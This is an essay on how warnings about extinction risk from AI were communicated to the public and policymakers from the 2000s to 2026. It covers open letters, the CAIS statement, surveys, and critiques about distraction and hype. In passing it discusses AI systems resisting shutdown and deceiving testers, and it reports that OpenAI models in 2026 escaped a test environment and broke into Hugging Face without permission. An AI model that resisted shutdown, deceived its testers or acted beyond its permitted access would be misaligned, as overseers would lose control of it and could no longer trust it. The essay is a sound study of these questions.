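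The press usually illustrated the subject with the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. In *Our Technological Future*, Dixon (2000) subtitled an article about Joy's warning "Star Trek or Terminator?" Scientific American's *The Rise of AI* (2016) introduced a special report with fears that "our machines may one day turn against us". Writers who used these images could skip a long explanation, since almost every reader already knew the plot, but critics could also use them to dismiss the warning quickly. Oren Etzioni, the head of an AI research institute, called it a "Frankenstein complex", and Hassabis blamed much of the alarm on people who did not work directly on AI and so thought more about "science-fiction scenarios".

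The films are closer to the argument than either side usually admits. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is roughly the fourth of the argument's six steps. But in the film this happens because Skynet has become self-aware, so viewers learn to look for self-awareness, which the argument doesn't need. The people who gave the warnings used fiction too. Wiener retold "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", in which magic grants a wish literally, with disastrous results. Those stories have no villain and probably fit his point better, but they didn't give newspapers an image like the Terminator's metal skull.

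It is uncertain how much harm the imagery did, because the evidence consists of headlines and remarks by critics, many of whom would have rejected the argument anyway. Not all journalists dismissed the argument as science fiction. When well-known scientists and businessmen voiced fears about AI, The Economist's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* argued that such a dismissal "seems like self-deception".

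### A letter and a film

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published the open letter that The Economist explained. Its few paragraphs emphasize the benefits of AI and call for research on how to obtain them while avoiding pitfalls. They don't mention extinction. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the astronomer Martin Rees and many AI researchers signed it.

The letter's mild wording made it easy to sign. A researcher could believe that superintelligence was centuries away and still want AI systems to do what people intend, so a signature revealed little about what the signer believed. The letter showed other researchers that respected colleagues considered the subject legitimate. Musk gave $10 million for such research. In 2023 campaigners also used a signed statement, this time to make a much starker claim.

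The Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a graphic film of about eight minutes, in November 2017. In it, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end and says that the technology already exists in separate parts. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons showed the film in Geneva during United Nations talks on the subject.

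The film was much easier to follow than the argument about superintelligence. A viewer only has to accept that drones, face recognition and explosives can be combined, and that somebody would misuse the result. In the film, people decide to kill and the machines do exactly as they are told. So its popularity doesn't show that eight minutes of drama could explain loss of control, which requires the viewer to accept that a machine might pursue a goal nobody intended. By the end of 2022, governments had still not agreed on the ban that the film's campaign called for.

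### What AI researchers made of the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

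The researchers split on both. Those who disagreed often said that testing would catch problems before release, that designers would not choose such a goal, or that people would monitor the system. Many assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were already dealing with the matter. About three-quarters thought that humanity would eventually build AI as general as human intelligence. Of the 30 who said at some point that this would never happen, nine later gave a date for it, so some apparently changed their minds while talking.

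Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. These figures are encouraging for advocates of long conversations, but they are weak evidence of persuasion because the researchers were judging their own beliefs, a "lasting effect" need not mean greater worry, and Gates had no comparison group. The method is also slow, since 15% of this sample is only about 15 people.

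Later in 2022, Gates and Burns, in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, tested written and recorded introductions. They asked randomly chosen authors from three machine-learning conferences to rate each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Each item received only 28 to 30 ratings.

| Place in the combined ratings | Author of the text or talk |
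|---|---|
| Highest | Jacob Steinhardt |
| Next | Vael Gates, Samuel Bowman |
| Middle | John Schulman, Stuart Russell |
| Low | Ajeya Cotra |
| Lowest | Joseph Carlsmith |

The participants preferred technical texts by machine-learning researchers. In their comments they asked for empirical evidence and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. People already worried about AI favoured Cotra and Carlsmith, so campaigners had probably been recommending texts that suited their own tastes.

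It is less clear that the preferred texts explained the risk better. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's four essays hardly discuss it before the last one. A text can score well for agreement by claiming little that anyone disputes. One reader suggested testing how much an author's standing mattered by putting respected researchers' names on the unpopular texts, but nobody did this. Gates is not an AI researcher and still came near the top, but the participants knew who was running the survey and had not yet been paid. With so few ratings, the middle of the ranking could easily have been different.

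Neither of Gates's studies seems to have been truly replicated. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), whose author compares it to Gates's project, reports interviews with 17 people who already worked on AI safety, so it cannot show how outsiders react. Field's survey reached researchers like those Gates interviewed, but it recorded their beliefs without measuring how a conversation or a text affected them. Both of Gates's studies drew on researchers who had formed their views before ChatGPT, and some of those interviewed did not know what the AI systems of the time could do. Their forecasts are now of historical interest. Researchers may still have the same complaints about speculation, but nobody has checked with the same texts.

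### What the period achieved

By the end of 2022 the subject had become a small research field. In 2009 a meeting of AI experts in California had concluded that safety should be researched but was not an immediate concern. By 2016 DeepMind and Bostrom's institute were publishing joint work on off switches. Much of the field's vocabulary came from Good and Bostrom. Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

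The warning also had rich backers, who drew their own conclusions about what to do. It persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, but he thought AI would be safer if it was widely distributed. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, with more than $1 billion in funding, to develop AI and publish all its results. Bostrom doubted that this was wise, because wide distribution could make the technology harder to control.

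Legislators had heard very little of these arguments. None of the authors in the first table wrote mainly for them, and the diplomats who saw *Slaughterbots* were discussing a different danger. Most of the public had never read the books and had learned about the subject largely from films and from newspaper articles that mentioned the films.

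## 2023: short warnings with well-known signatories

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, ran seven small surveys of Americans, and in each one at least 80% said they knew the chatbot. Campaigners now had a large audience, but few of these people were going to read a book like *Superintelligence*. Over the next few months, they turned to short public statements and relied on well-known signatories to make people take the warning seriously.

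### A letter, a resignation and a sentence

The first of these texts was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of about 590 words dated 22 March 2023. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, while policymakers set up regulators, audits, liability rules and a way to track large computing facilities.

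Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at launch, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also lists Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some DeepMind engineers as signatories. The total eventually reached 31,810.

The letter contains part of the six-step argument. It describes a race to build "digital minds" that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Its last question, after others about propaganda, jobs and machines that might replace people, is whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. It does not explain why a system would resist correction, or use the word "extinction". Readers who wanted the reasons had to follow the footnotes to a dozen books and papers. One was by Joseph Carlsmith, whose writing had been rated lowest when Gates and Burns asked machine-learning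 researchers to rate introductions to the subject.

Nine days later, Future of Life Institute staff had to clarify the letter's demand in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explained that the pause would not apply to all AI research, or to any systems already on the market. The letter had already said that it was not calling for a pause on all AI research, so some people had probably reacted to the headline. The large AI companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

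In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT. The Guardian's headline of 2 May called him the "godfather of AI" and named misinformation as the danger. By April, while still at Google, he had already said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. His departure therefore added little to the argument, but it was a more expensive signal than a signature because he gave up a senior job. (He was 75, so the cost was lower than it would have been for a younger engineer.)

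On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which was 22 words long according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023). It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, professors at Chinese universities and one US congressman, Ted Lieu, also signed. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed every signature by email or personal contact.

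| | Pause letter, March | Statement, May |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 590 words | 22 words |
| Demand | A six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, then regulation | None, beyond making the risk "a global priority" |
| Best-known names | Musk, Wozniak, Russell, Harari | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| Dangers named | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
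| Reason given | Nobody can understand or reliably control the systems | None |
| Left unexplained | Why a system would resist correction, and why six months would be enough | How extinction would happen, how likely it is, how soon, and what anyone should do |

The March letter and the May statement drew different signatories in large part because they demanded different things. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could hardly have signed the March letter and gone on training larger models, but the May statement required nothing of him. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%, and whether they feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses or loss of control. A person who had signed the March letter, commenting on the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*, liked the May statement partly because such a simple claim made it easier to assemble a broad coalition.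 The drawback, as with the open letter of 2015, was that a signature showed little about the signer's beliefs.

### What a list of names can do

According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the center added a preamble more than twice as long as the statement. The preamble says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement is meant to create *common knowledge* of how many experts share that concern. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it.

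Suppose 100 researchers are privately worried, but each will speak only if she knows that at least ten others agree. Nobody speaks, and each takes the silence as a sign that she is alone. If an organiser collects eleven signatures in private and publishes them together, all 100 can speak, although none has learned anything new about AI. It is hard to say how far this happened in 2023, because ChatGPT was also changing researchers' views.

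The list gave people outside the field a reason to listen. A legislator who can't check the argument may reasonably take note when two of the most cited computer scientists in the world say they are worried. But the list didn't show how common that worry was among researchers. Nobody published the number who declined to sign, and many respondents to Field's later survey thought that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Opponents also included well-known researchers such as LeCun, who worked at Meta and had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. Credentials couldn't settle a dispute among these three, so a legislator who had heard from both sides still needed to know their reasons.

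The most powerful signatories also made people suspicious of their motives. In *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### In front of governments

Bengio and Russell could give some of those reasons in July, when they testified to the Senate subcommittee. The signatures may have helped get them invited, but only five senators attended. Russell explained how training differs from ordinary engineering, which is the second of the six steps. Bengio named four things a government could try to influence: who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems' goals match people's, how capable the systems are, and how much they can affect. The fourth covers deployment, which the six steps omit.

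The British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This wording was milder than the May statement, and governments could accept it without endorsing any claim about extinction. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, also announced a plan for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. That plan, one result of the short warnings, led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which experts set out the evidence at length.

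On 6 December senators led by Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, held a forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Such a title would have been hard to imagine in the Senate a year earlier. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, was one of the experts who spoke, and she was sceptical.

Omaar (2023) accepted that advanced AI could in theory cause an existential catastrophe through an accident, through deliberate misuse or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. She objected mainly to how people described the risk. She argued that language such as "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used in the Financial Times, conveys a narrative rather than facts, plays down the benefits and polarises the debate. She compared the alarm to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a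 particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The media had also amplified that fear, which did not come true.

The comparison shows that a frightening story about science can be wrong, but it gives little reason to think that the one about AI is. Physicists could answer the fear of black holes by pointing out that cosmic rays have for billions of years hit the Earth with more energy than the machine can produce. Researchers have no equivalent record for systems more capable than people. Neither the March letter nor the May statement used religious language, so this part of her criticism applies to other advocates.

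She told the senators that experts disagree about the risk, and that policymakers have to contend with it because they can't know which group is right. She doubted that an IPCC for AI would help, because AI safety research was so young that the panel might find only a "brittle consensus". She suggested an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which would define AGI, design tests for it and agree in advance whom to notify if somebody built it. Such an institute might help detect AGI, but a government would still have to find out whether anyone could control the system. The warning might also come too late to act on, as in Wiener's bottle factory example.

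Omaar also quoted a survey's conclusion that it was no longer clear which scenarios experts find most plausible. This is a harder problem for the signatories, because a senator could read the statement's 22 words, recognise every name and still not know what to guard against.

### The first measurements

In December 2022, before either text existed, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran one of the first experiments on warnings about extinction. Ten groups of 50 people, recruited in the United States and the Netherlands through the survey website Prolific, each saw one news item or video, seven of them in English and three in Dutch. The experiment was a *pre-post survey*, so participants answered the same questions before and after seeing the item. They listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated the chance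 that AI would do so. Otto (2023) summarised the results in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*.

On average, 40% of a group moved AI up their list or named it for the first time, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean estimated chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women changed their answers more than men.

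The true effects are probably smaller. There was no comparison group, and somebody who has just watched a video about AI and extinction is likely to think of AI when asked about extinction a minute later. The scoring also treated a person whose estimate fell the same as one whose estimate didn't change, although Otto replied to a critic that the full paper also reports average changes. Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's unweighted participants are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted.

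Commenters on Otto's summary also disagreed about whether a famous name makes a warning more persuasive. A CNN video with Stephen Hawking's name in the title did especially well, and Geoffrey Miller suggested this was because people regard Hawking as a genius. Jakub Kraus pointed out that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had performed unremarkably. Most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker. Two examples are too few to settle the question, but they give little support to the idea that fame alone persuades.

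In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again in groups of 50. Two of the items were interviews about the proposed pause.

| Item | Moved AI up the list or newly named it | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk | Rise in concern, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on the pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
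| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The gap between 52% and 48% is only two people, but the gap between The Economist and Fox News is 11 people and harder to dismiss. The Observatory attributes it to trust, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in the most effective sources and only about 58% in Fox News. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content, and a report on the White House's response may contain less of the argument than an essay. The article about Hinton came near the bottom on all three measures, so in this case featuring a very eminent scientist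 was not enough to make an article as effective as most of the others.

Longer articles tended to raise awareness more than shorter ones in the two studies, though there were exceptions. If a larger test confirmed this, it would be a reason to question the shift to very short texts, at least for people who can be persuaded to read to the end.

### Agreeing with 22 words

Several pollsters put the May statement to the public word for word. Jamie E and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, reported a Rethink Priorities poll conducted on 2 and 3 June, which sampled 2,407 US adults according to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*. An estimated 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*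 reported that 70% agreed when YouGov put the statement to 1,001 US voters from 18 to 21 July. It also reported that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

The poll's results call for some caution because the institute that commissioned it openly aimed to press lawmakers into action, and even more because agreement varied so much depending on who was asked. In a UK government survey of several countries, agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% agreed.

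The AI Policy Institute also conceded in the same announcement that AI was less salient than other political issues. AI Impacts, which collects such surveys, reports that fewer than 1% of people call AI the most important issue. The 70% figure is therefore evidence that people are concerned about AI, but not that they rank it above other issues.

Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement, which many experts had signed. They sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed into categories, and a comment could fall into more than one.

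| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to the ranking. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was presumably meant to convey how serious the risk was, but it gave people something specific to reject. Many named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Younger people raised other priorities more often than older people (43% to 28%). Some of these people might well have supported rules for AI if the question had not asked them to compare it with nuclear war.

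Other objections came from gaps in the explanation. Several of those who expected people to keep control believed that an AI system can do only what somebody has programmed or told it to do. Wiener had complained about the same belief in 1960, and the second of the six steps addresses it, but the May statement contained nothing to correct it. Science fiction came up surprisingly seldom, given how often critics had mentioned it in the years before. However, people may not know where their doubts come from, and Moss and Sleegers warn that stated reasons can be rationalisations.

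They also read the comments of people who agreed, without analysing them formally. Many of the comments only repeated that AI was a risk. Respondents had little incentive to write more, so this is weak evidence that the signatories' names had persuaded people without giving them an argument to repeat. García Martínez later found the statement useful for opening her meetings with parliamentarians, but she then had to supply the argument herself.

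### Searches and awareness

The attention did not last, at least in Google searches. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and the Bletchley summit five months later had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero throughout 2023, so few of the people who looked up the danger went on to look up what governments might do about it. Wilson, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had the impression that the subject had also mostly dropped out of major press coverage after the burst of 2023.

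Search data is a crude measure of interest. Google reports searches relative to the busiest period, so a single spike makes every other month look quiet. Trippenbach and colleagues describe interest as growing from a very low base. People also tend to search for something when it is new to them, so somebody who read about the statement in May 2023 and has worried ever since may have had no reason to search again.

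The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest the opposite. In December 2022, more than 90% of participants named neither AI nor robots among the likely causes of extinction. The Observatory told a commenter that they typically thought of climate change, asteroids or pandemics. Otto's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share of Americans who named AI without prompting as 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in a later survey. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported a higher figure in 2026. Otto calls the method rough, and some participants clearly did not take the question seriously.

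These surveys happen to have been taken before and after the public warnings of 2023. Awareness rose by about five points between December 2022 and April 2023, when people were discovering ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its letter. It rose by three points over the following year, which included Hinton's resignation, the May statement, the Senate hearing, the summit and the forum. With about 300 people in each survey, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

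## 2023 to 2025: the charges of distraction and hype

After the public statements of 2023, people who warned about extinction kept hearing that such talk distracts from the harm AI already does, and that it helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. A critic can make either objection without disputing any of the six steps, so repeating the steps doesn't answer it.

The worry about distraction is older than ChatGPT. In a 2022 interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

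### Present harms

Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds. They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

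The four critics' "none" was too strong. The letter mentioned propaganda and jobs, and the critics agreed with its proposal for tools that distinguish real from synthetic media. But it didn't mention the workers who filter disturbing outputs or the artists whose work companies use without paying.

They also objected that talk of "minds" shifts responsibility from companies to machines. This complaint is about wording rather than attention, and a campaigner can easily accept it. For example, "Companies are building systems they can't control" keeps responsibility with the companies.

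In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." After Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". In June 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which argued that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

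In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed more concrete harms: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Legislators can meet the victims of these harms, which gives critics an advantage over anyone describing a future loss of control.

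Defenders usually answered that people can care about both present harms and future risks. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) made this case in Time, and Price, a philosopher, argued that regulators would handicap themselves if they ignored either kind of risk. Some people on the other side agreed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared a joint statement on AI harms that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had signed. In sharing it, she cited her working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both need urgent attention.

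Although both kinds of risk matter, talking about one could still take attention away from the other, and whether it does has to be measured.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

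Participants saw either five headlines with short opening texts or no headlines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

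The table compares people who read headlines about existential threats with people who read no headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
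| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
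| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was significant. The other rating, in the second study, fell by 0.42 points, which only just missed significance. The third study did not reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that the true effect on perceived impact probably lay between about −0.2 and +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which describes these results better than their unqualified title does.

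They also report that participants are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried" about the present. These claims go slightly beyond the data. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, but people can worry a great deal about an event they think is unlikely. Participants also gave both kinds of harm similar scores for impact, which is odd if they were imagining everyone dying. Perhaps they pictured something milder, or the ten-point scale was too short to show the difference.

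### What a survey cannot settle

The experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. They don't show what happens after months of coverage, or how legislators, funders and editors divide their time. Participants could rate one risk as more worrying without lowering their rating of another, but a Senate subcommittee that holds ten hearings a year and spends three on loss of control has only seven left for other subjects. Extinction warnings could therefore reduce the number of hearings on bias even if voters stayed as worried about it as before. They could also increase that number if alarm about AI persuaded the subcommittee to hold fifteen hearings instead of ten.

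Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that concern about existential risk had distracted institutions from AI's present harms, and found few. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding, and searches for the topic held steady or grew. The Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues think international meetings naturally take up global problems.

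Their examples make it implausible that interest in present harms collapsed. But nobody can observe how much attention those harms would have received without the extinction warnings, so a smaller loss remains possible. Swoboda and colleagues concede some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data may do little to prevent extinction. Swoboda's co-authors include Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute.

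Other researchers still take the worry about institutions seriously. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. The review describes the effects on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, said when the Zurich study appeared that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction seemed to have helped each other on Biden's order.

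### Who gains from a frightening product

The *Nature* editorial also made the second objection, arguing that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Hanna and Bender wrote that reports about existential risk misdirect regulators to "imaginary scenarios". They noted that in summer 2023, AI companies had made "toothless" voluntary commitments to President Biden about the most significant risks. On this view, an executive who says his product might end the world also tells investors that it is extraordinarily powerful, and distracts legislators from his company's current conduct.

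This objection combines a claim about motive with a claim about truth. Suppose a legislator thinks the warning has a 10% chance of being correct, and that executives would issue it for commercial reasons either way. Hearing it from them should leave her estimate at 10%, because they were equally likely to issue it whether it was true or false. A suspect motive makes the executives' testimony worthless, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

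The claim about motive is also uncertain. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that extinction warnings caused this, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Tobacco and energy companies, by contrast, typically played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company profited from fear. However, a company could welcome vague talk about AI's future power and still dislike specific complaints about its present conduct.

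*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions whether industry leaders are sincere. It argues that if they believe their systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. They could reply that their competitors would carry on without them, but an outsider can't easily tell whether an executive believes this or merely finds it convenient.

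The motives of executives who play down AI risk can be questioned, as can the motives of those who warn about it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. His company also stood to lose from strict rules on powerful models. Anyone who ignores executives' warnings because of their motives should ignore their reassurances for the same reason.

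### Testing the usual reply

People who warn about AI risk usually reply that independent scientists give the same warning, as do employees who gave up shares in their companies so they could speak. Swoboda and colleagues point to the non-executives who signed the 22-word statement, and Price points to leading AI scientists such as Russell.

Such witnesses can persuade a legislator in a way that an executive can't. Suppose a professor with nothing to sell would have a 60% chance of signing if the warning were correct and a 30% chance if it were wrong. Her signature should then raise the legislator's estimate that the warning is correct from 10% to about 18%. A second professor who reached the same view separately would raise it to about 31%. But if the second signed only because he trusted the first, his signature should barely change the estimate.

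Critics doubt that the scientists are independent. Gebru and her co-authors wrote that many academics are "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They also attributed the focus on hypothetical risks to *longtermism*, the view that people today should give great moral weight to the far future. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. These connections don't show that any signatory was insincere, but many may have learned the argument from the same few books, so a long list of names may contain fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

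An employee who resigns and gives up valuable shares is hard to dismiss as a marketer, because she loses money by speaking. Her loss is good evidence that she is sincere, but she can still be wrong. The public also hears from an unrepresentative group, because people who leave over their worries have a reason to speak publicly, while colleagues who stay because they are not worried rarely do. Restrictive agreements like those alleged at OpenAI may silence other worried employees. The number of resignations, including those of 2026, is therefore a poor guide to how many people inside the companies are worried.

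The reply is effective against the claim that the warning is only marketing, but not against the claim that the scientists and former employees have made an honest mistake.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a milder case against the warnings. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity and the internet did, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species and expect its largest effects to take decades.

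They argue that a new method takes time to come into use, because companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, safety checks slow adoption further.

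Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the paperclip machine. They argue that an organisation would try an AI system on less important decisions before letting it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. They regard AI systems that deceive their testers as an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help detect the deception.

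This reply's weakest point is its assumption that systems act only where people have given them access. In 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face without permission. The attack was far from catastrophic, so it doesn't refute the view, but it shows that a system can do serious damage before anyone has trusted it with an important job.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, which astronomers put at 2% until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

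Price would probably answer that this uncertainty is a reason for care. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. He uses the rate of serious airline accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. But his rule doesn't settle what to do about a danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remedies conflict. Letting only a few organisations have powerful AI might contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and make society less resilient to ordinary misuse. This conflict is a harder problem for campaigners than the charge of distraction, because extra hearings can't remove it.

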